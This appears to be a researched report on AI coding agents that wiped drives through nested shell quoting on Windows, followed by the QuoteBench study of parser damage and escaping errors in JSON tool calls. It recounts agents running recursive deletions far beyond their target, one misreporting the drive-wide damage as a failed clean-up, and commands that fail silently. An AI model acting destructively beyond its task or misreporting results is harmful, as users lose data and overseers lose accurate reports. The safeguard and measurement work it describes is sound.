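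The records leave little doubt that the agent meant to delete an empty Desktop folder. It described the command as "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd". The same line then started Python to check whether that folder still existed, with the path written correctly. Cursor's command parser also recorded the full path, so the text still named the right folder when it left the model.

The evidence for the actual target is just as strong. The command produced about 95 KB of output, mostly "access denied" messages for files in places such as `Program Files`. Deleting one empty folder on the Desktop could not have produced those messages. In its next reasoning block, the agent wrote in Chinese that `rmdir` had mistakenly deleted the root of the C: drive because of a problem with quotation marks, and that the move had succeeded.

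The agent's diagnosis deserves less weight than the output, since the model may have inferred the cause from the error messages. Cursor's log also has two entries for the deletion of a watched folder. They came 13 and 22 minutes after the command, though the user treats them as matching its time.

The log also has no record of the user approving the `rmdir` command, because the user had switched on auto-run, which lets shell commands start without approval. It does show that the user accepted the agent's previous step, which deleted a file with Cursor's separate file-deletion tool. Cursor's table of files deleted by AI didn't record the loss either, since it covers only deletions made with that tool.

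Cursor replied that the case matched known behaviour on Windows, where `cmd.exe` can resolve a path wrongly when quotation marks are nested. Cursor said the agent should have deleted only the one folder, and declined to give a date for a fix.

### Published explanations of the change

The commands in the three cases have the same form, but the explanations place the fault differently. The articles about the F: drive emphasise PowerShell's treatment of the backslash. The Codex user thinks `rmdir` may have lost its argument. The Cursor user blames `cmd` for stripping the outer quotation marks and leaving the inner path "degraded", but does not show what text remained.

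*[Windows] Agent Shell* is a fourth account, also from Cursor's forum. On 28 July 2026 an agent used the same form of command to remove a temporary folder on D:, and Windows recorded about 210,000 file deletions in roughly 40 seconds. The user blames a backslash before the closing quotation mark, and the fact that the shell was working inside the folder it was deleting. But the logged path doesn't itself end in a backslash, because the agent added that one to escape the quotation mark.

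Cursor told this user that they had identified the cause correctly and that the quoting "can collapse so the delete resolves to the drive root". It did not mention the working folder. Cursor's replies are the best support for the quoting explanation, because the company can compare many reports, but they do not show the text at each step.

A lone backslash does appear in *CRITICAL BUG*, a report about Google's agent Antigravity. After reviewing its log, the agent wrote that it had run `rmdir /s /q \` and that Windows had interpreted this as a command to delete the root of C:. This supports the last step of the explanation for the F: drive, but it doesn't show how a complete path could have turned into a backslash.

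The backslash explanation doesn't fit one logged command in the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. The command had nested quotation marks with no backslashes in front of them. Codex was trying to remove one folder, but the user lost other files from a folder two levels above it. Nested quoting may therefore cause more than one kind of failure.

Better logs would settle much of this. According to Microsoft, PowerShell 7.3 can trace the arguments it passes to an external program, so a harness could save the text that reaches `cmd`. That text would not show what `cmd` did next, because `rmdir` is built into `cmd` and never receives a command line of its own.

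Most of the other Windows deletions from 2026 have no surviving command. In the same OpenAI thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, which began in early March, users reported losing 370 GB, 700 GB and 240 GB. Many had given Codex full access to their machines. OpenAI staff asked for the commands and logs, but some users had lost those too.

Some of these may have been quoting failures, and others may have had different causes. A September post in the thread describes a Mac whose Documents folder emptied although the session log contained no command to delete it. The size of the thread is a reason to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how many of the cases were quoting errors.

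### OpenAI's Windows safety rules

On 19 March 2026 OpenAI added two safety rules to the descriptions of Codex's command tools, which the model reads before using them (full text in iceweasel-oai, 2026, *add specific tool guidance for Windows destructive commands*). First, the model must not build a deletion or move across two shells, for example by listing paths in PowerShell and passing them to `cmd /c`. It should use one shell throughout, preferably with PowerShell's own `Remove-Item` and `Move-Item` and the `-LiteralPath` option. Second, before any recursive deletion or move, it must check that the resolved absolute path is inside the intended workspace or a folder that someone has explicitly named.

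Staying in PowerShell avoids the parser that seems to have caused the trouble. `Remove-Item` runs inside PowerShell, so its path never has to become part of a Windows command line. The agent still has to quote the path correctly, but only by PowerShell's rules.

`-LiteralPath` addresses a different problem, which is that `Remove-Item` treats square brackets as part of a wildcard pattern when given the usual `-Path` option. In *Possible catastrophic deletion triggered by Remove-Item path expansion in Cursor*, a user describes an agent trying to delete a folder called `[episodeId]`. The agent first used `Remove-Item`, then tried escaping the brackets, and finally used `cmd /c` with nested quotation marks. The user reported losing the contents of an F: drive. If the agent had used `-LiteralPath` at the start, it might have had no reason to change shells.

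Checking the resolved target means expanding the path to its full, final form, such as `E:\work\data_scrubbing\qa,comma`, and deciding whether deletion is permitted there. On its own, this would probably not have prevented the three deletions. The agents meant to delete the right folder, and its path would have passed a check made in PowerShell before `cmd` received the text and deleted something else. The check is reliable only if no other parser reads the path afterwards, so it depends on the rule about using one shell.

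Because `rmdir` interprets its arguments inside `cmd`, a harness on Windows can't check a finished argument array the way it could on Unix. To get the same assurance, a developer has to resolve the path first and then pass that exact path to a function that deletes it.

The rules are also only instructions, which a model can overlook. The user who lost the workspace had already argued that safeguards in prompts are fragile, and wanted Codex itself to log the final path and refuse to delete a drive root, the workspace or its parent folder. The March rules apply only to Windows, while a check on the resolved target would also have caught the `$HOME` deletions that Willison wrote about in July.

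A sandbox can enforce a boundary whether or not the model follows instructions. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI built one because Windows had nothing suitable. It runs each command with reduced permissions, and any program the command starts inherits them. By default, commands can read most files but write only in the workspace and other folders the user has listed.

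If `rmdir` had targeted the root of F: inside this sandbox, Windows would have refused to delete anything outside the workspace, but the rest of `data_scrubbing` would still have been at risk, as with Docker's sandbox. Wiesen's first prototype blocked changes to the `.git` folder, where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history, so a user could restore any files already saved in Git.

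Full access mode turns off the boundary. OpenAI warns in its documentation that Codex might then take unintended destructive actions that lose data. People still have practical reasons to choose it. Wiesen writes that before the sandbox existed, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or allow them all. One user in the March thread had switched to full access because Codex could create files in the sandbox only through Python scripts.

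### Approving a command that looks correct

Cursor had no sandbox for terminal commands on Windows, so its advice relied mainly on human approval. It told the user who lost the C: drive to set auto-run to "Ask Every Time" and turn on File-Deletion Protection, though it admitted that this feature mainly catches `rm`. It also suggested keeping backups outside the working folder and adding an agent rule that forbids recursive deletion commands.

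An approval prompt would probably not have prevented this deletion. It would have shown the full path of the empty Desktop folder, where the user expected it. To object, the user would have needed to know that PowerShell and `cmd` handle backslashes differently and that combining them had wiped other people's drives. The Codex user made the same point about `qa,comma`, saying that the command would have looked safe to someone approving it.

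A later thread, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, describes an agent that tried to remove one add-on folder and started deleting from the root of `D:`. A commenter argued that reviewing a command helps only if the reviewer can interpret it in their head exactly as `cmd.exe` would, "which nobody does mid-task". Cursor agreed that the collapse of the path "isn't visible at a glance", but still recommended Ask Every Time, saying that it at least stops commands from running silently.

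In the thread about the C: drive, someone also objected to that setting, for a different reason: if every shell command triggers a prompt, most of the commands will be harmless, and people will learn to confirm by reflex, even when a command is dangerous. The proposed alternative was to ask only about recursive or forced deletions. Cursor accepted the argument, called the proposal "the right direction", and added that the prompt would matter most when the resolved target was a drive root, the home folder or anything above the workspace.

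If the harness asked for approval less often, people would be more likely to read the prompt, but they would still see the command as the agent wrote it. To catch these deletions, they would need to see the path that `rmdir` will use, and the harness can't get that path from the command's text without reproducing how both shells parse it.

Blocking the risky form outright is easier. The user who lost the D: drive in July wrote a script that runs before each of Cursor's shell commands. The script blocks a deletion if a backslash comes directly before the closing quotation mark, if the shell is working inside the target folder, or if the target is a drive root. It asks the user about any other deletion. This approach doesn't require predicting what `cmd` will do with the path, and the agent can try again using `Remove-Item`. However, the script will also block some harmless commands, and the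 user acknowledges that if it crashes, Cursor runs the command anyway.

Cursor called such scripts the strongest protection available to that user, but they have to act before the deletion starts. In the July case, the error messages listed folders across the D: drive, but the agent treated the result as a failed clean-up of one temporary folder. The user asked Cursor to stop any deletion whose errors include paths outside its target. That could limit the damage, but Windows was recording about 5,000 deletions a second, so even a monitor that reacted within one second would have been too late to save thousands of files.

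## QuoteBench: measuring what an extra parser does to a correct command

The deletion reports rarely show whether the agent wrote a bad command or a later parser damaged a good one. Li and colleagues designed QuoteBench to separate these two causes. They specify in advance what each command should achieve, save the exact text a model writes, and send that text to the shell along different paths. If the same text works on one path and fails on another, the difference must come from the path.

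### Tasks based on real failures

Li and colleagues published the study on 13 August 2026. They began with 86 failures from their own sessions with coding agents, 50 with Codex and 36 with Claude. They also screened 412 public reports and read 34 in full. In 17 of those, the model had written a faulty command for Bash or a similar shell. The harness was at fault in ten others, and the remaining seven were outside the study's scope. Five of the 17 faulty commands had to pass through a second parser, such as a remote shell reached through `ssh`.

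QuoteBench has 14 families of tasks based on these failures. Some involve writing a file, writing JSON or recording a change in Git. Others involve finding, renaming or searching files, or passing exact text to another program. Two families simulate a command that runs on another machine. Each family has four tasks, for a total of 56. One is a control with harmless text, and the other three add difficulties such as quotation marks, dollar signs, line breaks or file names that begin with a hyphen.

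The model has one attempt at each task and must reply with a single Bash command. The harness runs the command in a fresh folder with no network access and stops it after 15 seconds. A checker then examines the result, which may be the exact bytes of a file, the arguments a program received or the Git history. Any command that produces the right result passes.

To test the checkers, Li and colleagues damaged correct results in 197 ways, for example by changing one byte or adding an unwanted file. The checkers rejected every damaged result and accepted a correct solution to every task. They may still miss kinds of damage that nobody tried, but a wrong file is very unlikely to pass.

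### One task on two paths

In the task that the paper works through, the model must create a file called `out.txt` with exactly these two lines and a final line break:

```
back\slash and `date` here
'single' "double" $(pwd) 100%
```

The obvious approach is to put the text between double quotes:

```
echo "back\slash and `date` here
'single' "double" $(pwd) 100%" > out.txt
```

Bash runs `date` and `pwd` and inserts their output. It also removes the marks around `double`, because the first one ends the quoted stretch and the second begins another. If the task runs in a folder called `/work`, the file might contain this:

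```
back\slash and Fri Jul 31 10:00:00 UTC 2026 here
'single' double /work 100%
```

Bash reports no error. A correct command puts the text between single quotes and writes each single quote inside it as `'\''`, which has the same effect as the sequence that Python's `quote` function uses:

```
printf '%s\n' 'back\slash and `date` here
'\''single'\'' "double" $(pwd) 100%' > out.txt
```

Run directly, this command writes the right file.

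Suppose the harness inserts the correct command into `bash -c "..."` without escaping it. An outer shell parses the whole line first, and the single quotes don't protect anything inside its double quotes. The outer shell therefore runs `date` and `pwd` itself and removes the quotation marks around `double`. The inner shell receives a valid command containing the altered text and writes the same wrong file as the `echo` version.

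Someone who had only the file could not tell whether the model wrote the bad `echo` command or the harness damaged the good `printf` command. The researchers can find out by running the model's saved reply again without the extra parser.

### Crossing the instructions with the path

Li and colleagues gave each model every task under two sets of instructions that differ by one sentence. The raw version says the reply will go unchanged to `bash -c` as a single argument. The other version says the harness will insert the reply between double quotes in `bash -c "..."`. This second version describes the extra parser but gives no advice about escaping.

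They then ran every reply both ways, whichever instructions had produced it. This gives four success rates for each model, each labeled with two letters. The first letter is the path the instructions described and the second is the path the command took, with R for raw (direct) and N for nested (through the extra parser).

```
                                 direct path    extra parser
instructions: direct path        RR             RN
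instructions: extra parser       NR             NN
```

An ordinary benchmark would compare only RR and NN, where the instructions match the path. Li and colleagues call this difference the matched gap. Adding and subtracting RN splits it into two parts:

```
NN − RR       =  (RN − RR)  +  (NN − RN)
matched gap   =  damage     +  compensation
```

Damage is the change in results when the same reply takes a different path. Compensation is the change when the path stays the same but the model is told about the parser before it writes its reply. The equation is arithmetic and holds for any results, so the experiment contributes the measurements of the two parts.

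For GPT-5.6 Sol, the counts out of 56 tasks are 53 for RR, 17 for RN and 51 for NN:

```
damage          17 − 53 = −36 tasks = −64.3 points
compensation    51 − 17 = +34 tasks = +60.7 points
matched gap     51 − 53 =  −2 tasks =  −3.6 points
```

The extra parser broke 36 commands that would otherwise have succeeded, but the model made up for nearly all of these failures by writing different commands. The ordinary comparison therefore shows a loss of only two tasks, which understates the parser's effect.

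Chance variation in what the model writes cannot explain the damage, which is measured by comparing a reply with itself. It could explain some of the compensation, which is measured by comparing two separate replies to each task. Li and colleagues therefore collected two more replies per task under each set of instructions. Compensation varied by up to 12.5 points between rounds but never switched between a gain and a loss.

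### What one unescaped parser costs

The main experiment tested eight models, each at its provider's default reasoning effort. Columns with two-letter headings give the number of tasks passed out of 56, and the others give differences in percentage points.

| Model | RR | RN | Damage | NN | Compensation | Matched gap | NR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 | 17 | −64.3 | 51 | +60.7 | −3.6 | 31 |
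| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 16 | −71.4 | 50 | +60.7 | −10.7 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54 | 17 | −66.1 | 50 | +58.9 | −7.1 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 14 | −73.2 | 45 | +55.4 | −17.9 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 54 | 16 | −67.9 | 33 | +30.4 | −37.5 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51 | 15 | −64.3 | 32 | +30.4 | −33.9 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48 | 17 | −55.4 | 17 | 0.0 | −55.4 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44 | 11 | −58.9 | 8 | −5.4 | −64.3 | 45 |

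Each model's score fell by between 55.4 and 73.2 points when its replies passed through an unexpected extra parser. Of the 415 commands that worked directly across all models, only 123 still worked through the extra parser. Better models wrote better commands for the direct path, but those commands were no more likely to work through the extra parser.

Even on the 14 control tasks, which contain no difficult text, the models lost 28.6 to 57.1 points, because the models use double quotes and dollar signs in ordinary commands too. For example, `rm -r "old logs"` loses its quotes when it is inserted into `bash -c "..."` without escaping. The inner shell receives only `rm -r old`, and `logs` becomes a separate argument to `bash`.

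The tasks remain solvable through the extra parser. Li and colleagues tried other reasoning settings, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 each passed all 56 tasks at their best setting, with instructions that mentioned the parser.

The extra parser also lowered scores on 42 difficult tasks kept private so that no model could have trained on them. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 73.8 points there and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 76.2. Running the public commands with the macOS versions of the standard utilities instead of the Linux versions changed some scores, but every model still lost many points.

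To check whether the laboratory `bash -c` wrapper was realistic, Li and colleagues replayed the same replies through a real `ssh` connection. The loss was identical for seven of the eight models and differed by one task for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This close agreement is expected from the shell's rules, because a command sent through `ssh` also passes through two shells. The replay confirms that the wrapper is a fair model of such commands, but it does not show how many agents send commands this way.

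### Two complete repairs

One repair is to escape the reply when the harness inserts it into the outer command, which satisfies the round-trip condition of Hermerschmidt and colleagues. Li and colleagues tried this on all 448 combinations of model and task, and every result was the same as on the direct path.

The other repair is to save the reply in a temporary file and run the file as a script, which avoids inserting the command into a string. This also reproduced all 448 direct results, along with 126 more from private tasks.

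Neither repair fixed any of the 33 commands that had failed on the direct path. The models had written those commands incorrectly, as in the `echo` version of the file task, so delivering them unchanged reproduced the mistakes.

Li and colleagues call the repairs trivial and present the measurement as their contribution, but a trivial repair is still easy to get wrong. *check-shell-quote*, a developer's script for testing how software builds `ssh` commands, records an incident on 18 May 2026. The software had escaped a user's prompt with `JSON.stringify`, a JavaScript function that escapes text for a JSON parser. As in the Codex session log, this left backticks and `$(...)` unchanged, so the remote shell executed the commands inside them before the agent received the prompt. The developer replaced the function with one that quotes text for a POSIX shell.

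Escaping also requires control over the code that builds the outer command. Harness developers normally have this control, but someone whose commands pass through another company's remote service may not. Without that control, a temporary script is more practical, although someone has to copy it to the right machine and remove it afterwards.

### Adapting to a parser, and failing without it

Six of the eight models recovered 30.4 to 60.7 points when their instructions mentioned the extra parser. A model that takes account of the wrapper in the file task might write this:

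```
printf '%s\n' 'back\slash and \`date\` here
'\''single'\'' \"double\" \$(pwd) 100%' > out.txt
```

The outer shell removes the five added backslashes and passes on the correct command. But if the command runs directly, the single quotes preserve those backslashes and they end up in the file.

The experiment also showed this drawback. When the six models' adapted replies took the direct path, they scored 28.6 to 64.3 points below their ordinary replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, passed 31 tasks instead of 53. The other two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had hardly adapted, so their scores barely fell.

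A further test used a wrapper with single quotes, which needs different escaping. The instructions described one wrapper or the other, and Li and colleagues ran each reply through both. These are the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol passed, out of 56:

```
                               double-quote wrapper    single-quote wrapper
instructions: double quotes    54                      7
instructions: single quotes    10                      53
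```

GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its commands for the wrapper described in its instructions, and most of those commands failed in the other wrapper. General caution would have helped with either, so it doesn't explain this result. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 showed the same pattern, while Qwen3.5-27B did equally well whether or not the description was right.

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 adapt its commands to a parser it knew about, but it didn't make ordinary commands more robust. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, the model's pass rate rose from 39.3% to 94.6% with a known parser and from 28.6% to 30.4% with an unexpected one. Each setting had one reply per task, so small differences between settings mean little, but the contrast between the two gains is much too large to dismiss.

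Adding advice on how to escape had mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 32 tasks to 46, GPT-5.6 Sol dropped from 54 to 49, and the two weakest models gained one task each. An accurate description of the path was already enough for the strongest models.

Even then, some hazards were harder to anticipate. Knowing about the parser recovered 50 points on tasks that involved writing JSON, where the quotation marks are plain to see, but only 18.8 points on tasks with awkward file names. Success fell by 12.5 points on tasks that involved finding files by a wildcard pattern.

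A developer who fixes an unescaped wrapper in a harness has to remove any warning about it from the model's instructions at the same time. If the warning stays, the model will still add backslashes for the old wrapper, and the repaired harness will deliver them exactly as written. On the benchmark's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol would then fall from 51 tasks to 31.

Training may produce a similar dependence without any warning in the prompt. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) reports that further training inside one harness shifts a model's preferences towards the actions that work best there, and that the model can fail when moved to another. Models could plausibly learn one harness's escaping rules in the same way, though the study doesn't show this because it concerns the choice of actions in general.

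### Effects on model rankings

The choice of path can change which model appears better. GPT-5.6 Sol passed one task fewer than Gemini 3.5 Flash on the direct path, but 18 more through a parser that both had been told about. Four other pairs of models also changed places, but the models in each pair were only one task apart on at least one path. The practical difference among the best models was small. GPT-5.5, which had a perfect direct score, passed 50 tasks through the extra parser, one fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

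Later studies found large effects from changing the whole harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that a different harness can reverse the ranking of models, and that an overall score can hide losses on one benchmark behind gains on another. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026), which tested agents that operate desktop and web applications, Kimi K3 fell from 87.66% to 32.72% on the same tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% on a benchmark with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one.

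These comparisons support Li and colleagues' advice to publish the execution path with every score. But they can change the tools, instructions and stored history as well as the parsing, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from quoting. QuoteBench can show this because it changes one parser and keeps the reply the same.

### JSON and shell tools

The same method works for parsers other than a shell. Li and colleagues took the direct-path replies of six models and pasted them into a JSON string without escaping. This lowered scores by 51.8 to 66.1 points, about as much as the extra shell did. Many of the results were invalid JSON because the first double quote in a command ends the string early. Using a correct serializer, a function that writes JSON with the necessary escapes, did not lower scores.

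So an extra layer does no damage if it encodes and decodes the text correctly. This matters for model providers' shell tools, where the model puts its command in a field of a structured tool call. In a separate campaign with 8,736 replies, six models wrote commands both as plain text and through these tools. The harness took the command out of its field and ran it on the direct path, so the campaign compared two ways of asking for the same thing.

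```
                     plain reply    shell tool    difference
Claude Opus 4.8      95.4%          98.0%         +2.6
Claude Opus 5        98.2%          97.4%         −0.8
Claude Fable 5       99.3%          97.1%         −2.1
GPT-5.6 Sol          96.9%          94.3%         −2.5
Gemini 3.1 Pro       98.8%          95.0%         −3.8
Gemini 3.5 Flash     95.7%          85.7%         −10.0
```

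Structured tool calls made little difference to most models. Gemini 3.5 Flash did noticeably worse with them, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for testing six models. The researchers treat this part of the study as exploratory, but it suggests that a structured tool call is neither a remedy for quoting errors nor a major cause of them, as long as the harness handles the JSON properly.

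### Failures without an error message

In the shell-tool campaign, between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failed commands produced the wrong result but returned an exit status of zero, which normally means success. The share depended on the type of instructions and the version of the utilities.

A harness that relies on exit status would report these tasks as complete. An agent would see no error message prompting it to retry, and might use the wrong file in its next step. The percentages come from commands that ran directly, but the file task shows that an extra parser can also cause a failure without an error message. To detect such a failure, the agent has to compare the file with what it meant to write.

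Checking the commands beforehand with ShellCheck would have missed most of these failures. Li and colleagues ran it on the models' replies, and it flagged 34.6% of those that failed only through the extra parser and 11.4% of those that survived. It missed the other failures because those replies were correct as commands for a single shell, and the fault was in the wrapper, which ShellCheck was not given.

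### Retries, and how common the problem is

QuoteBench gives a model one attempt, while a working agent can usually read an error and try again. Microsoft's *Don’t rewrite your CLI for agents* (2026) gives some idea of what retries can achieve, using a test with an invented command-line program that needed more than 30 settings. One version took the settings as ordinary options, and another took them as a single JSON string that the agent had to quote for the shell. Five models tried each version five times, mostly on Windows.

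Every run with ordinary options succeeded. The three strongest models also succeeded every time with JSON, but across all five models JSON cost 4 to 11 times as much per task, largely because of retries. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote correct JSON but failed three of its five runs because it never got the text past PowerShell. Microsoft repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a Mac, where agents use Bash. There, the JSON version cost only 1.5 times as much as the options, compared with 9 times on Windows.

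The test is small, and some retries had other causes, such as mistakes in the JSON itself. Still, it suggests that strong agents recover, with extra attempts, from most quoting errors that produce a message. It provides little evidence about errors that produce no message.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied longer tasks in which agents controlled Android phones by shell command. It compared agents that had only Bash with agents that also had four file and database tools that handled escaping. With the extra tools, GPT-5.3 Codex gained 11.8 points in one harness and 14.3 in another. No other combination of model and harness changed by more than 1.4 points. The paper names shell quoting as one reason for the gains and gives two pairs of runs as examples, but it does not measure how much of the improvement quoting explains. Quoting errors therefore probably persisted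 for at least one model even when the agent could retry.

Li and colleagues chose the QuoteBench tasks to cover known kinds of failure, and they say the scores do not estimate how often quoting errors occur in everyday use. A 60-point loss means that an unescaped parser would do great damage where one exists. The researchers inspected only six public agent systems, which is too few to show how many harnesses contain such a parser.

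Studies of complete runs also don't establish how common quoting errors are. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents and attributed most failures to epistemic errors, roughly mistakes in what the agent knew or assumed. A wrong assumption about the number of parsers could be one of these, so the finding doesn't imply that quoting errors are rare.

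The benchmark also covers only Bash and similar shells, which leaves out the PowerShell and `cmd.exe` combinations behind the Windows deletions. A failed task produces a wrong file or argument rather than a lost home directory. Newer models have also come out since July. A leaderboard from 13 November in *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of legal questions, lists Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4. These may be better at adapting to a parser they know about, but they have no obvious way to adapt to one that nobody mentions, so the damage from an undisclosed parser may have changed much less.

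### Responses to the study

The longest public response, the blog post *QuoteBench and the Command-Path Problem* (16 August 2026), applies the results to Codex. It points out that every Codex command crosses at least one boundary on its way to the disk, and lists the JSON tool call, the sandbox and remote control as places where damage could occur. But a boundary is harmful only if it alters the text, and the post includes no measurements of Codex. It also acknowledges that the Codex sandbox largely avoids the problem because it checks programs as they start, after the shell has parsed the command.

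Codex doesn't tell the model which boundaries its commands will cross, and the post suggests that it should. QuoteBench supports this suggestion only if the description is exact. If Codex told GPT-5.6 Sol about an unescaped parser that wasn't there, the model would do much worse than with no description.

On the paper's Hugging Face page, a reader who builds agents wrote that they log the arguments of every tool call but never what happens to the text afterwards. Li and colleagues replied by pointing to the `ssh` replay. No independent replication appears to be public yet. The researchers have released all 56 tasks, the checkers and 12,999 records of replies and results, so others can rerun the saved commands without paying for new model output. The private tasks remain unpublished, so outsiders can't check those results in the same way.

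## Code and commands inside JSON tool calls

A correct JSON serializer escapes a command so that it arrives intact, as Li and colleagues confirmed. In most tool calls, though, the model writes the JSON itself, so it has to write a program and at the same time escape it for the JSON parser that reads it first.

### The envelope and its contents

The envelope of a tool call is the structure around its content, which consists of the tool's name and the fields it takes. A harness can check the envelope mechanically by confirming that the JSON parses, that a required field exists and that the field holds a string. These checks don't show whether the string is the one the model meant to send.

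This three-line Python script prints two names on separate lines:

```
names = ["may", "june"]
text = "\n".join(names)
print(text)
```

In a tool call, the same script looks like this:

```
{"code": "names = [\"may\", \"june\"]\ntext = \"\\n\".join(names)\nprint(text)"}
```

A JSON string cannot contain a real line break, so the breaks between the script's lines are written as `\n`. The script also contains a `\n` of its own, which Python turns into a line break when the script runs. That one must be written as `\\n`, which the JSON parser turns back into `\n`.

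```
in the JSON text    after JSON parsing           role in the script
\n                  a line break                 ends a line of code
\\n                 a backslash and an n         Python's code for a line break
```

If the model omits the second backslash, the JSON is still valid, but the parser puts a real line break between the two quotation marks. Python then rejects the script because an ordinary string can't continue onto the next line.

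That mistake produces an error, but failing to escape `\b` doesn't. In many regular expression languages, `\b` marks the edge of a word, so the pattern `\bmay\b` finds "may" but not "mayor". In JSON, `\b` stands for a backspace character. A model that doesn't double the backslashes searches for "may" between two backspaces, finds nothing, and could wrongly conclude that a log has no entries for May.

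### Why a schema can't catch a missing backslash

Providers can force a tool call to match its schema through schema-constrained generation. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. At each step, software limits the choice to tokens that could still lead to JSON that fits the schema.

OpenAI calls its version strict mode and recommends always using it. The schema must mark every field as required and forbid extra ones, so an optional field has to be one that accepts an empty value. Strict mode is off by default in Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's two developer interfaces. Without it, the model tries to follow the schema but may fail.

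When the model reaches the `\n` in the script's second line, the string stays valid with either one backslash or two, so the software allows either. It has no copy of the intended script to check against. The constraint therefore ensures that the text will parse, but not that it will parse back to the original, as the round-trip condition requires.

When a schema constrains the model's output, a missing backslash before a quotation mark truncates the script. Suppose the model writes `"names = ["` and means the last mark to open the word "may". The JSON parser treats that mark as the end of the string. The schema then allows only another field or the end of the call, so the tool receives `names = [`, a valid string that holds a fragment of the script. Without the constraint, the model would have kept writing the script, and the parser would have rejected the whole call.

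*Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) documents such a rejection. A model put a C program into a terminal input field without escaping the quotation marks around a file name, so the JSON parser failed and the harness, Terminus-2, rejected the command. The paper describes a repair that runs only after normal parsing fails. The repair looks for a quotation mark followed by the next expected field, treats that mark as the end of the string, and escapes every quotation mark inside the string. This is a sensible guess about where the program ends, but the paper reports no success rate.

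The JSON itself can break if the model reaches its output limit. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 agents on building spreadsheets that value companies. Among 23,186 tool calls, 317 tried to write a file without giving its path, and 150 sent the shell tool no command. The researchers attribute both errors to a limit on reply length, which destroyed the arguments of long calls. Doubao 2.1-pro sent the same empty file-writing call six times in a row until its time ran out. A schema constraint would not have helped, because it restricts which token comes next and cannot extend the length limit.

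### Aider's test of August 2024

Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding assistant Aider, measured whether JSON makes models worse at programming. He asked four models to return code in two ways. One was Markdown, which marks off code with a fence of three backticks above and below and requires no escaping inside. The other was a JSON response. Willison (2024), in *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*, passed on the pass rates, each an average of five runs:

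| Model | Markdown | JSON | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 54.1% | −6.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder V2 (July 2024) | 60.6% | 51.1% | −9.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 60.0% | 59.6% | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 60.8% | 57.6% | −3.2 |

The newer GPT-4o scored 56.9% when tested in OpenAI's strict mode, then a new feature. Willison noted that the difference between this and 57.6% might be chance. Strict mode's guarantee of valid JSON could only have helped if invalid JSON had caused the failures, and the result gives no sign that it had.

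The pass rates don't show why the models did worse with JSON. The models may have made escaping mistakes, or they may have written worse code because they had to escape it while writing it.

Gauthier recommended Markdown, which is less likely to produce confusing nested quotes, though its code fences can also conflict when nested. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, for Markdown documents containing code examples. In 38.0% of the outputs in the main test, the content was right but the fences were wrong. Typically the model put the whole document inside a fence of three backticks and used three more around an example, so the fence that closed the example could also close the document. When the instructions asked for four backticks for the outer fence instead of three, the share of documents with correct fences rose from 10.3% to 32.4%.

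JSON performed well in the same study. Its nested objects open and close with different brackets, while a Markdown fence can open and close with the same characters. Lee and Kang wrote many of their prompts to provoke the collision, so the 38.0% does not represent the error rate in everyday use. Source code rarely contains a line of three backticks, so Gauthier's advice is reasonable for an assistant that mostly returns code.

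### Newer models

The models Gauthier tested are more than two years old, and most of the penalty has since disappeared. In Li and colleagues' shell-tool experiment, tool calls made little difference for five of six recent models.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 309 tasks that required calling functions with the right values, such as finding the area of a triangle from its base and height. In one version, the model made an ordinary tool call for each function. In the other, it wrote a whole Python script that called the functions and sent the script as a shell command inside a single tool call. The script had to pass intact through a JSON parser and a shell before it reached Python.

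Eleven models did at least as well with scripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% to 82.8%. Three did much worse:

| Model | Ordinary tool calls | Script in a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |

The scripts from all three models contained a backslash and an n where there should have been a line break, so Python rejected any script longer than one line. A JSON parser turns `\\n` into those two characters, which suggests that the models escaped their line breaks once too often, though Patel and colleagues leave the cause open.

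They do rule out the prompt as the cause. It told every model to use real line breaks rather than `\n`, and the smaller GPT-5-nano followed it correctly. But the prompt could still have contributed, because its instruction is correct for the script, while the JSON string that encodes the script has to contain `\n`. A model could easily confuse the two.

The paper also attributes the failure to model generation, but GPT-5.4-mini doesn't fit that explanation because it came out seven months after GPT-5-nano. A developer who switches to a newer but smaller model should probably test for this error again.

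The benchmark can also miss quoting errors, such as a lost quotation mark, because its scorer ignores punctuation and capital letters when it compares a value with the correct answer.

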